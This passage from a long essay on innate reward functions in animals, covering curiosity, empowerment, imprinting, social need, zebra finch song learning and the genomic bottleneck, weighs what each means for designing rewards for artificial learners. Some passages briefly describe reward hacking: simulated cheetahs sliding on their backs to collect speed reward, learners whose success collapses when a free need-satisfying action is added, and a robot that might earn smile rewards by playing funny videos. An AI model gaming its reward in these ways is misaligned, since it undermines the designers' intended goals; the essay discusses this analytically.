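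People may therefore use novelty to decide where to look and learning progress to decide what to practise. These participants all had years of experience, though, so the experiments can't show which reward a newborn starts with.

### Whether curiosity has to be built in

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that an AI may not need a curiosity reward, because curious behaviour emerges when it helps the learner get other rewards. This requires a world with enough novelty that the learner can't inherit the right behaviour, but not so much that information becomes useless. The learner must also be able to use what it discovers, remember it, and live long enough for learning to be worth the effort. Gwern points out that plants are never curious and that the young are more curious than the old.

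The blog post *Emergent exploration* gives an example. Suppose place A always gives a reward of 0, and place B gives the same reward at every step, equally likely to be 1 or −1, but the learner doesn't know which. A learner that tries B can stay if the reward is 1 and leave if it is −1. If it has *L* steps to live, trying B is worth 0.5 × (*L* − 1) on average. That is zero for a single step but 4.5 for ten, so a learner that only maximizes reward will explore.

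Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need… for Exploration*, tested the idea on artificial learners trained across many related tasks with no bonus for exploring. The learners came to explore anyway, but not if the tasks had no repeated structure or the learners had no memory.

The learner in the example already knows that B might be worth 1, and Rentschler and Roberts's learners had practised on many earlier tasks. A newborn wolf has neither advantage. In animals, natural selection takes the place of that training, but it can pass on only what fits in a genome. Gwern makes a similar point about kittens, which have to relearn how to be cats because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into them. The argument is therefore a good reason to leave curiosity out of some AI systems, especially ones that share experience or learn from large human datasets, but a much weaker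 reason to think that an animal could do without an innate reward for exploring.

### A few general drives or many specific ones

Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about AI and neuroscience, accepts that curiosity is mostly innate but thinks that a few general drives explain most human motivation. He gives the other main role to empowerment, which roughly means keeping many options open. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it as the capacity of the channel from a learner's actions to its later perceptions:

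empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and what the learner perceives afterwards

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. When nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the learner can bring about. A pup that can reach four places has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of empowerment. A pup that can reach two has 1 bit, and one pinned under a littermate has none. The leaf adds nothing to the pup's empowerment because the pup can't influence it, so rewarding empowerment doesn't draw the pup to this kind of noise.

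*My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* covers Byrnes's disagreement with Cannell and includes Cannell's replies. Byrnes thinks that infants can't realistically work out which actions would empower them, and that evolution instead gave them many specific drives, such as a fear of heights, that tend to have the same effect. Cannell replies that infants learn to control their limbs through a general empowerment signal, and later use the same signal to learn to influence their parents. In his view, even the desire for status is learned this way. He makes an exception for sex, which often does nothing to keep a person's options open.

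The simulations by Gruaz and colleagues partly support Byrnes. Learners that sought empowerment explored poorly in every type of world. At first they didn't know what untried actions would do, so unexplored places seemed to offer little control and the learners stayed where they had already been. This counts against empowerment as a newborn's only drive, but Cannell combines it with curiosity, which could supply the missing knowledge first. Empowerment also has a limit as a goal in itself. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports a proof by David Abel that no agent can maximise both empowerment and plasticity, the agent's capacity to adapt.

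Byrnes's best argument for specific drives is that an animal can't safely learn where to be by trial and error, because it could drown, freeze or meet a predator in the wrong spot. A simple calculation on what it sees could make good places pleasant to look at. Byrnes thinks this explains part of people's taste in landscapes, although the calculation would be too crude to recognise a tree. Cannell thinks the value of information explains the same tastes. They even disagreed about whether an unchanging river view still provides information after three years at the same window.

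Their positions are closer than this suggests. Byrnes proposed that fully describing the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, and Cannell said this sounded reasonable. They differ more over how much the specific parts matter. Byrnes guesses that he would count about thirty innate reactions behind social instincts and that Cannell would count about five.

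Newborns provide one way to test whether innate drives are specific or general. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes cites evidence that the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces and speech. The face detector seems to respond to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern simple enough for a genome to specify. A general drive doesn't easily explain this preference, because a newborn has had almost no time to learn why faces are useful. But the preference shows only that some specific drives exist, which Cannell already accepts.

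A stronger test would compare objects that offer the same opportunities for learning and control. Such a test could examine Marblestone's conjecture in Asterisk about beavers and sticks. An experimenter could raise beavers without sticks, then offer them sticks alongside unfamiliar objects of similar weight that are just as easy to carry and chew. If only general drives motivate the beavers, they should be equally interested in both and lose interest at the same rate. A lasting preference for sticks would be evidence for a specific drive, particularly if a related rodent that doesn't build dams, raised in the same way, didn't show that preference.

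In Sweden in the 1960s, Lars Wilsson found that beavers he had raised apart from adults still built dams, and that they piled material over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water. General curiosity wouldn't explain why that sound mattered so much, but the sound may have triggered building directly, without any reward. Showing that sticks are rewarding would require finding that beavers learn a new behaviour to get them, as rats learn to press a lever for a chance to play.

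### When exploration needs a pointer

A general exploration reward is enough when the learner can try most of what its world contains, mistakes do little harm, and it can later use whatever it has learned. A robot that has to map a small building probably needs nothing more. But an animal could learn far more about its world than it has time for, and most of it would be useless. Byrnes points out that a purely curious learner might study the shapes of clouds indefinitely. It might even ignore the outside world and mentally run Rule 110, a very simple computer program that produces endless complicated patterns.

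Suppose a young beaver has 200 kinds of things to learn about, would make equal progress on each, and divides its time in proportion to the reward. Sticks then get 0.5 per cent of its time. If an innate circuit multiplies the reward for learning about sticks by 100, they get 100/299 of its time, or about a third. The beaver still has to discover how sticks float, bend and wedge together. The extra reward only makes it likely to do so before it needs a dam. Marblestone suggests that similar circuits direct young squirrels to acorns and humans to faces and voices.

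Multiplying a learning reward is not enough if an animal must keep doing something after it has nothing left to learn from doing it. In the boxes experiment by Singh and colleagues, a learner would soon have learned all it could about opening boxes, and a reward for learning progress would then have given it no reason to keep opening them until the food appeared. The reward that performed best was for opening the box itself. A beaver that has nothing left to learn about sticks still has to carry them to the dam, so it would need either a direct reward for carrying sticks or a learned reason to want the dam.

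## Rewarding attachment and imitation, so that the young learn from others

Young beavers usually live with their parents until they are about two years old, so a beaver that likes sticks grows up beside adults that know how to use them. Marblestone's list of intermediate rewards includes two that would help it benefit from living with them. A reward for social bonding keeps a young animal close to whoever feeds, protects and teaches it. A reward for mimicry makes copying another animal satisfying, even if the copying brings no other benefit.

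A mimicry reward could greatly reduce trial and error. Learning in the ten-step task was much faster when every right step brought a reward, but few real tasks reward each step. If an adult demonstrates the task, a reward for matching the adult can show the learner at each step whether its action was right.

Imitation helps only if the model is worth copying. A gosling that followed the first fox it saw would be eaten, so a young animal first has to learn whom to stay near.

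### How chicks learn whom to follow

Imprinting is the rapid learning by which chicks, ducklings and goslings become attached to a particular moving thing, usually their mother, during a short period soon after hatching. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychedelic Drug MDMA May Reawaken ‘Critical Period’ in Brain to Help Treat PTSD* (2019), a gosling without a mother will bond with an object, even a lifeless one, about a day after hatching, but can no longer do so a day later. Chicks and goslings, the best-studied species, follow their mother for warmth, protection and guidance to food. They peck or graze for themselves almost from the start, unlike the birds in Marblestone's example, which are fed by their parents.

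In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis separated chicks' innate preferences from what they learn by seeing. They kept newly hatched chicks in the dark, then let them choose between a stuffed hen and a red box. The chicks came to prefer the hen within about a day if they had had some general stimulation, such as time in a running wheel. The head and neck mattered most, and a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat attracted them about as much. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found a similarly broad preference for movement. Newly hatched chicks approached dots that moved like a walking hen or a walking cat.

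The inborn preference is therefore crude, covering anything that looks or moves like an animal. This is usually enough to direct a new chick to its mother, because she is nearly always the nearest animal. The chick then has to learn to prefer that particular individual. When the researchers showed chicks the red box for an hour or two, the chicks later preferred it to an unfamiliar object. Damage to a small region of the forebrain prevented this learned preference but left the preference for the hen intact.

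Reward plays some part in imprinting. Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese reported in 1969 that day-old chicks and ducklings learned to step on a pedal that switched on a flashing light, before they had imprinted on anything. Exposure also matters, since chicks can imprint on an object that they only watch, without following it or getting food or warmth from it. This is hard to reconcile with Hull's theory that such attachments grow out of bodily needs.

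In 1986, Johnson and Horn found that chicks with forebrain damage could learn from a reward without coming to recognise the object that provided it. These chicks learned to press a pedal to see an object about as well as healthy chicks did, but afterwards they showed little preference for that object over an unfamiliar one. So an innate reward probably draws the chick towards anything roughly hen-like, and exposure teaches it to recognise the particular one it finds. An engineer who wanted to copy this would need a crude detector, a recogniser that learns without reward, and a rule that transfers the reward from whatever the detector picks out to the familiar individual. The chick experiments provide the least evidence about that rule.

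### Company as a need

Company also seems to be a basic reward for mammals. In 1958 Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one covered in soft cloth and one made of bare wire. The infants clung to the cloth mother even when the wire one held the milk bottle. If they had only learned to associate a mother with food, they should have preferred the wire one.

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for the neurons behind this need. They separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister in the first ten minutes after they met again. After five days alone, an hour together was enough to satisfy the need. All six strains of mice reacted this way, but some much more strongly than others, so genes probably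 affect the size of the need.

The researchers then watched individual neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. One group became active when a mouse was alone and went quiet as soon as its sister returned. Another group did the reverse. When the researchers switched on the isolation neurons in a mouse that already had company, it sought more company, and it avoided the chamber where the neurons had been switched on. Switching on the reunion neurons made isolated mice less eager for company, and they preferred the chamber where this had been done. Reunion also released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward, although the main recordings came from only three mice.

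The need for company works much like hunger. Being alone is unpleasant, reunion is rewarding, and the need fades once the animal has had enough. Unlike exploration, this need fits Hull's idea of a drive that corrects a shortage, although it wasn't on his list.

The isolated mice mainly lacked touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider for three days were as eager for contact afterwards as mice that had been alone. Isolated mice sought less company after running through a soft cloth tunnel thirty times, while a bare tunnel had no such effect. The cloth also quietened more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons. The circuit evidently responds to a kind of touch that sisters usually provide and that cloth can partly replace.

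If rats are like the mice in the divider experiment, the male rats that Marquardt and colleagues kept behind a barrier may have suffered as much from a lack of gentle touch as from a lack of wrestling.

Liu and colleagues provide good evidence that mice need company and that this need has its own circuit in what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. They tested adult mice that had always lived in groups, though, so their results can't show that the need is present from birth or that it helps young mice learn.

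### A juvenile period for learning from company

If evolution built the rewards as a curriculum, as Marblestone suspects, some of them should matter more at particular ages. Nardou, Lewis and colleagues seemed to have found such an age in mice in *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA* (2019). They let each mouse explore two unfamiliar kinds of bedding, kept it for a day with its cage mates on one kind and for a day alone on the other, and then let it choose again. A mouse that had found the company rewarding should now spend more time on the bedding it associated with company.

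The researchers tested male mice at 14 ages between 3 and 16 weeks, using each mouse only once. The shift towards the social bedding was greatest at 42 days, around sexual maturity, and had disappeared by 98 days. Mice of both ages learned equally well to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so the older ones had not simply become worse at learning about places.

The change seems to involve oxytocin, a hormone and brain signal that also plays a part in the pair bonds of prairie voles. In young mice, oxytocin weakened certain connections in the nucleus accumbens for a long time, but in adults this effect was much smaller. A single dose of the drug MDMA restored both the effect and the social learning in adults for at least two weeks. It did not restore the learning if the mice were alone after the injection or if the researchers blocked their oxytocin receptors. Nardou, Sawyer and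 colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, got the same result with psilocybin, LSD, ketamine and ibogaine, but it lasted for different lengths of time, including less than a week with ketamine and at least four weeks with ibogaine.

Adult mice in Dulac's laboratory plainly still wanted company, which suggests that it remains rewarding after mice grow up. The bedding test measures whether a mouse links company with a place, but Nardou and colleagues acknowledge that it also measures how much the mouse dislikes being alone.

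A more recent experiment, reported in *Adolescent mice exhibit lower reward sensitivity than adults* (Misiołek, Chrószcz and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on whether this juvenile period exists. It used the same strain and a similar test, but gave the mice three days with siblings and three days alone instead of one of each. The adults learned best. Among them, 71 per cent shifted towards the social bedding by more than the average for all the mice, compared with 39 per cent at about 38 days old and 46 per cent at about 43 days, almost exactly the age at which the 2019 experiment had found its peak. The age difference mostly disappeared among mice that had initially disliked the social bedding.

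The same laboratory had earlier reproduced the 2019 result with the shorter training, so that result probably wasn't due to chance. Adults may need more days to learn, or they may care more about siblings than other cage mates. Either way, adult mice can still learn from the reward of company, and for now the juvenile period is weak evidence for a curriculum with fixed ages.

### How a zebra finch learns its song

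Songbirds are the best example of animals that seem to find matching a model rewarding. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult male, usually his father, by about 35 days of age. He starts with disorganised sounds and practises up to 10,000 times a day, according to Technology Networks' *Dopamine's Role in Self-Driven Song Learning Revealed in Zebra Finches*. By about 90 days his song has settled into its adult form. He gets no food for singing well, and he does most of his practice well before he uses the song to court females.

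Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, looked for the signal a bird uses to judge how well he is singing. They recorded from dopamine neurons that connect to Area X, a part of the basal ganglia that songbirds use for singing. Each bird sang alone while a computer played a distorting sound over one chosen syllable. The sound played half the times he sang the syllable, which tricked him into thinking he had sometimes sung it wrongly, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017).

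Suppose a clean syllable is worth 1 to the bird and a distorted one 0. If half are distorted, he should expect 0.5, so a clean syllable is 0.5 better than expected and a distorted one 0.5 worse. The neurons fit this pattern, firing less after a distorted syllable and more at the moment when a distortion could have come but didn't. This is the same prediction error as in the wrestling example, except that the bird's own singing takes the place of an outside reward.

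But those birds were adults, and the mistakes were artificial. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six juvenile males as they made and corrected their own mistakes. They measured dopamine in Area X from day 61 to day 100 and tracked 25 syllables. They calculated how close each attempt at a syllable came to the bird's eventual adult version and compared that with his previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25.

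Dopamine depended on how an attempt compared with recent ones, so an attempt that would have raised it early in training would lower it later, when the bird had come to expect better. Over the following few hundred attempts, the song tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine.

The researchers judged quality against the bird's own adult song, so they showed that dopamine tracks progress toward the song he ends up singing, which may differ from his father's. A further analysis gives some evidence that dopamine also tracks imitation. When a bird was adding a sound from his tutor's song to one of his own syllables, the attempts that contained the sound came with more dopamine than those that didn't.

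Kasdin and colleagues only measured dopamine, and they say that proving it drives the learning would require switching it on or off for particular syllables in young birds. Work by Richard Mooney, John Pearson and others at Duke University, published in the same issue of Nature, provides some of the missing evidence. *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (Duke Today, 2025) describes how young males in that experiment practised alone in soundproof rooms. Dopamine again tracked the quality of each attempt, and the birds needed dopamine signalling to learn their song. But blocking it altogether could harm learning in several ways, so the more precise experiment is still worth doing.

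The error signal can explain how the song improves, but not obviously why the bird sings so much. Once he expects his usual standard, good and bad surprises roughly cancel out, so singing is about as rewarding on average as staying silent. The Duke group also found that whenever the bird sings, the brain areas that produce song raise dopamine in Area X through a second chemical, acetylcholine. This may make singing rewarding in itself, while the error signal shapes what he sings, though that is a guess. A designer who wanted a learner to practise this much would probably need both a reward for practising and an error signal.

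### What the finch inherits and what it learns

Marblestone sums up the case by saying that the bird has an innate instinct that makes it want to copy older birds. That is roughly right, but some parts of the system are innate and others are learned:

| Part of the system | Innate or learned? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine connections to a brain area for song | Innate | They are part of a specialised song system that zebra finches share |
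| Readiness to memorise a song early in life | Innate | Young males normally memorise one by about 35 days |
| Which song to copy | Learned | Zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches sing like their foster fathers |
| A leaning towards typical zebra finch song | Partly innate | Males raised without a tutor sing oddly, but when later generations copy them, the song becomes nearly normal within three or four generations |
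| The rule that a closer match is rewarding | Probably innate | Birds practise and improve alone with no other obvious reward |
| How good the next attempt should be | Learned | Dopamine depends on the quality of recent attempts |
| The movements that produce the song | Learned | The bird needs weeks of practice and has to hear himself |

The matching reward seems to be partly innate and partly learned. The genome can't fully specify what triggers it, because the song differs from father to father. Instead, the genome seems to specify a general rule, "reward sounds that match the stored song", and the bird learns which song to store by listening. *Correctness is its own reward*, a 2025 paper on self-guided learning, describes this as building an internal reward function. Marblestone thinks the finch first learns something like a Thought Assessor for the match and then uses it to train his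 singing. According to Kasdin and colleagues, it is still unknown how the brain stores the song and compares each attempt with it.

Hull would have had a simpler explanation. The father's song comes with food and warmth, so a young bird might learn to find the sound rewarding, and would then also enjoy making similar sounds. But this learned reward should fade once the song no longer predicts food. Kasdin and colleagues separated young birds from their parents at about 47 days old, and the birds kept refining their songs for weeks. This counts against Hull's explanation, although a learned reward could fade slowly.

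Birdsong is also stronger evidence than play that a rewarded activity trains a later skill. A finch that never hears a tutor, or can't hear himself practise, grows up with an abnormal song, whereas rats that grow up without play-fighting have subtle deficits that experimenters argue about.

### How the reward changes when a female arrives

Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, repeated the distortion experiment with adult males that sang either alone or to a female. They measured dopamine at 19 sites in Area X across 14 birds. When a female was present, the difference between the dopamine responses to clean and distorted syllables fell by about half, from an average score of 7.4 to 3.4.

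Instead, dopamine in Area X rose sharply when the female called during the male's song. Her calls had much less effect while he was silent, and recordings of female calls had no reliable effect even while he sang. Thirsty males also became less interested in water when they were courting, and their dopamine response to a light that signaled water shrank.

Roeser and colleagues found that dopamine error signals shrank during courtship but did not vanish, and that the drop after a mistake shrank much less than the rise after a clean syllable. They didn't test whether the song itself stopped changing. Their recordings therefore support a weaker claim than Marblestone's in Asterisk, which is that the circuits suppress error signals during courtship and so freeze the learned performance. The findings fit a reward function whose rules stay the same but whose output depends on the situation, so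 that a bird is rewarded for accuracy when alone and for the female's reply when courting.

The experiment gives more direct support to Marblestone's idea that different brain areas get different training signals. Singing errors changed dopamine at every site in Area X, but at only two of nine sites in a neighbouring part of the striatum that isn't connected to the song system. Dopamine in both areas also responded to water when the bird was alone. A designer could likewise send the score for singing only to the part of the learner that controls singing.

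### Whether imitation needs a reward of its own

Songbirds are among the very few groups of animals that learn their calls by copying, so a special reward for copying in finches is weak evidence for one in beavers, wolves or people. Neal Miller and John Dollard, who worked in Hull's tradition, showed in 1941 that food can train rats to copy. Rats learned to follow a leader through a maze when following got them food, and to go the other way when that was rewarded instead. If copying a parent usually brings rewards such as food, a general-purpose learner will pick up the habit without an innate reward for copying itself.

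The psychologist Cecilia Heyes develops a modern version of this view in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that people learn how to imitate, much as they learn to read. A baby sees its hands as it moves them, and adults often copy its expressions, so it learns to link the sight of each action with the feeling of doing it. On her account, culture passes on both skills and the ways of learning them, while genes supply powerful general learning, some tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a temperament that makes company rewarding.

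The best evidence for an inborn ability to imitate used to be that newborns stick out their tongues at adults who do the same. But in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks, with 11 different gestures, and found no sign that they were copying. This supports Heyes's view that the ability to imitate is learned, but a child could learn how to copy and still have an innate reward for doing it.

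Some behaviour in older children looks like copying for its own sake. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, so that these steps were obviously useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them, but the children still copied them. The children may have enjoyed matching the adult, but they may also have assumed that the adult had a reason for the steps, or wanted to please the adult. They had also had three or four years in which copying adults had usually worked.

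The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, takes a position between the two. He defends innate learning mechanisms against what he calls Empiricism, and counts Heyes's view as a contemporary form of it. But the mechanisms he defends exist largely to let people absorb a culture, and include biases in learning and a fast way of acquiring the values of the surrounding group. People might then be born with no particular values but ready to pick them up, as a finch is ready to pick up a song.

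Heyes's view challenges the mimicry reward on Marblestone's list, but hardly affects the one for social bonding. Her account relies on infants who like company and attend to people, because they could not otherwise learn from their culture. Experimenters could test for a mimicry reward with the approach that produced evidence against Hull's account of exploration. If copying is rewarding only because it has led to other rewards, children should lose interest in copying someone once those rewards stop, and children whose parents rarely rewarded them for copying should copy less. If copying is innately rewarding, both groups should keep doing it.

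Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, proposes rewarding robots for the social cues that infants seem to respond to from birth, mainly simple facial expressions and the emotion in a voice. He argues that a robot rewarded for fewer cues would learn too slowly, and that adding more would mean the designer was dictating the solution. To check the reward, he compared its scores for 437 short video clips with people's judgements of how desirable it would be for a robot to have caused each scene. The correlation was 0.491, so the scores explained about a quarter of the variation in the judgements. The software often mistook excitement for fear or anger.

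Covid restrictions prevented trials with robots, so nobody yet knows what a robot would learn from this reward. The reward would be open to a similar shortcut to the mouse's need for company. A mouse can partly relieve that need with a cloth tunnel, and a robot rewarded by smiling faces might get just as much reward by playing people funny videos.

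## Fitting a reward into a genome

A finch's liking for sounds that match a stored song has to pass from parent to chick in DNA, which has limited space and must also carry everything else the chick inherits genetically. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which takes two bits to record because there are four kinds. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, roughly the content of an old compact disc, as *Lost in translation* points out. The 3 gigabytes that Patel mentioned on his podcast allows a byte for each base pair. Most of the genome probably does nothing for the brain. Chris Rands, Gerton Lunter and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8 per cent of it, or some 60 megabytes for the whole body.

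A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated how much information a full list of them would require. Picking one target out of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so the list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per synapse, it would be about 17,000 times too long. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome could hold a table of every possible connection between them about two thousand times over.

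By this arithmetic, the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, but it could still hold a rule that generates them. Zador's simplest example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", would wire up a grid of any size. So we can't infer from the genome's size how much of an adult's skill is innate, only that whatever is innate must have a short description.

### Why a reward takes less space than a skill

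Another of Zador's short rules is to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays best. This one-line instruction can lead to a network with millions of weights. Rewards save space in the genome in the same way, by specifying what counts as success and leaving the animal to learn the rest from experience. A pup that gets a reward for wrestling learns about its own weight, its littermates' habits and slippery ground by wrestling, so its DNA doesn't have to encode any of that.

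Byrnes guesses that the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code. Five thousand lines of 60 characters would fill 300 kilobytes, about half a per cent of those 60 megabytes. He thinks describing everything an adult has come to like, down to a particular river or neighbour, would take millions or billions of lines. Cells don't run code, and nobody knows how much DNA it takes to build a circuit that does the work of one line, but the genome seems to have plenty of room for the reward function.

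Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested how much a reward with a very short description can do. The learners explored small grid worlds with keys and locked doors. Their extra reward depended on four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. Each event had three numbers, setting how much it mattered, how far one occurrence satisfied the need for it, and how fast the need came back. The whole reward "genome" was twelve numbers, or 48 bytes.

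After an evolutionary search over 120 such genomes on two tasks, Metoyer tested the winning reward on a third task not used in the search. Learners with this reward succeeded 46 per cent of the time, averaged over training, compared with 0.4 per cent for learners rewarded only for finishing the task. But only 4 of 20 learners with the winning reward had mastered the task by the end of training. All 20 did with an older, handmade reward for exploring, picking up the key and opening the locked door.

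The twelve numbers also leave out most of what a genome would have to encode. Metoyer wrote the program that recognised a pickup or an opened door, but a genome has to build its own detectors. The handmade reward's success suggests that a more specific detector can be worth having, although that reward also differed in that the need for the door kept coming back. The search also could not prepare the learners for something it had never included. When Metoyer retrained learners with the winning reward on one of the original tasks and added a free action that satisfied all their needs at once, their average success fell from 83 to 14 per cent.

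### Compressing the skill itself

Zador draws a different conclusion from the same budget. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and that the genome encodes it in compressed form through what he calls a genomic bottleneck. Other things being equal, an animal born with 98 per cent of its adult ability will outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. One of his examples is burrowing in deer mice. Different species dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

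Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tried this kind of compression on artificial networks. They gave each neuron a binary tag, representing the molecules on a cell's surface. A much smaller network, which served as the genome, took the tags of two neurons as input and set the strength of the connection between them. They repeatedly trained the large network on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and used the small one to rebuild the large one.

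| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network compressed about 3,500-fold played the video game BeamRider almost as well at the start as a trained one. A simulated cheetah could run from its first attempt with a network compressed about fivefold. Cheetahs that learned from scratch often found odd ways to collect the reward for speed, such as sliding on their backs, but those with compressed networks ran normally. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similarly large compression for recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another.

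These results challenge Marblestone's argument, because if a genome can carry a skill, a reward is less necessary to train it. But the tasks stayed the same across generations. A network that started from a genome trained on digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started at random. A genome trained on photographs helped with house numbers, mostly through the early layers, which pick out general visual features. The method also copied what each network had learned back into its genome, which can't happen in wolves, although Shuvaev and colleagues think natural selection would eventually have a similar effect.

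Compression probably works best for whatever stays the same across lives, leaving learning to handle the rest. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are. A reward for finding fruit would fit that division well. The deer mice are harder to interpret because they could inherit the digging movements or a liking for tunnels of a certain shape, and the fostering experiment can't separate the two.

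### The parts of a reward circuit

Genes affect the brain by controlling which proteins its cells make, and when. Cells that switch on different genes become different types. Some of their proteins sit on the cell surface and guide growing nerve fibres to the right partners. Others are receptors, which determine whether a cell responds to a particular hormone or transmitter. Fairly loose rules of this kind can be enough to produce a working network. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved only the probabilities of connections between cell types and got simulated networks that could compute and control movement without learning.

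To reward a wolf pup for wrestling, the genome would have to build four things:

- a detector that is active during wrestling and mostly silent otherwise
- a connection from the detector to a signal that changes what the pup learns, such as dopamine
- a strength, so that wrestling is worth more than a nap but less than escaping a bear
- a schedule that turns the reward up in a pup and down in an adult.

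Biologists have evidence for each of these parts in some animal, though rarely for all four in the same reward.

### Detectors for looming shapes and faces

In Asterisk, Marblestone's main example of an inborn detector is the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. It gives the steering subsystem its own source of visual information, separate from the visual cortex, and he thinks it detects motion, threats and faces before the young animal has learned what they are.

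The evidence for innate responses to threats is strong. Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister reported in 2013 that mice ran for shelter or froze when a dark disc expanded above them like an approaching hawk, and did so much less often when they saw other moving or dimming shapes. Two years later, Congping Shang, Peng Cao and colleagues found that switching on one type of neuron in the mouse colliculus could trigger the same defensive behaviour. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists the response to looming shapes among behaviours that seem to come from development alone, along with newly hatched turtles heading for the sea.

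The evidence for an innate face detector is less clear. Human newborns prefer face-like patterns, and Zador cites monkeys that had never seen a face but preferred faces the first time they saw them. But in a 2017 study by Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues, monkeys raised without seeing faces looked at hands more than faces and didn't develop the usual face areas in the cortex. In 2024 Gongchen Yu, Richard Krauzlis and colleagues found that neurons in the colliculus of adult monkeys respond to faces within about 40 milliseconds, which suggests an innate detector. But the neurons' preference for faces largely disappeared when the researchers cut off the normal input to the visual cortex. The colliculus of adult monkeys therefore seems to get much of its information about faces from the visual cortex, which learns. Newborns could still have a cruder detector that works without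 the cortex.

A detector can also trigger a reflex without producing any reward, so a mouse that runs from a looming disc need not have learned anything from it. To produce a reward, a detector's output has to reach the learning signal, and the colliculus has a route to it. Eleanor Dommett, Peter Redgrave and colleagues showed in 2005 that flashes of light could activate dopamine neurons in anaesthetised rats through the colliculus, but not through the visual cortex. The flashes had no special meaning, so the experiment established the route but not an innate reward for any particular sight.

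### Twenty kinds of dopamine neuron in a fly

The connection between trigger and learning is easiest to see in the fruit fly. Marblestone notes that a fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different part of the mushroom body, where flies learn what smells predict. Some kinds respond to sugar and others to electric shocks. If an experimenter activates the right ones while a fly smells something, the fly will later approach or avoid that smell, even though there was no sugar or shock.

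This is good evidence that genes can build several separate teaching signals and send each one to its own group of learning cells. We learn much less from it about how complicated the triggers can be, because the tongue has a receptor for sugar but no receptor detects a good wrestling match.

### What cell-type counts can prove

If mammals have many such circuits, the regions that produce innate rewards should contain many specialised cell types. Two atlases of the mouse brain, published together in Nature in 2023, roughly fit this prediction. Marblestone cites the one by Fei Chen and colleagues, in which a disproportionate share of the cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. For the other, Zizhen Yao, Hongkui Zeng and colleagues sorted about four million cells into more than 5,300 clusters by which genes were active. They also found more types in the lower parts of the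 brain, but those types were more alike than those higher up.

Marblestone's explanation is that a learning network can repeat a few cell types, much as the code for an eight-layer artificial network is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one. An innate circuit can't rely on learning to sort out its connections, so each one has to form because one cell carries a protein that another recognises. That usually requires distinct cell types.

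The counts fit his theory, but they would also fit others. The hypothalamus and brainstem control breathing, swallowing, body temperature and hormones, and these functions would need specialised cells even if play were not rewarding. The number of types also depends on how finely the researchers divide their clusters. A cortex with few cell types could still contain much innate wiring if the same types connect differently in different places. Marblestone told Patel that the atlases don't show how the cells connect or what they do.

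Finding a cell type that is active during one kind of event, and showing that activating it changes what the animal seeks, would be more convincing evidence. The isolation and reunion neurons that Dulac's laboratory found in mice come close. A few dozen such results would support the theory better than identifying another thousand clusters.

### Prairie voles and the strength of a bond

The best-known case of genes changing a social reward comes from prairie voles. They usually form lasting pairs after mating, while closely related meadow voles usually don't. The two species have much the same hormones, but their brains have receptors for them in different places. Male prairie voles have many more receptors for the hormone vasopressin than male meadow voles do in the ventral pallidum, a region involved in reward.

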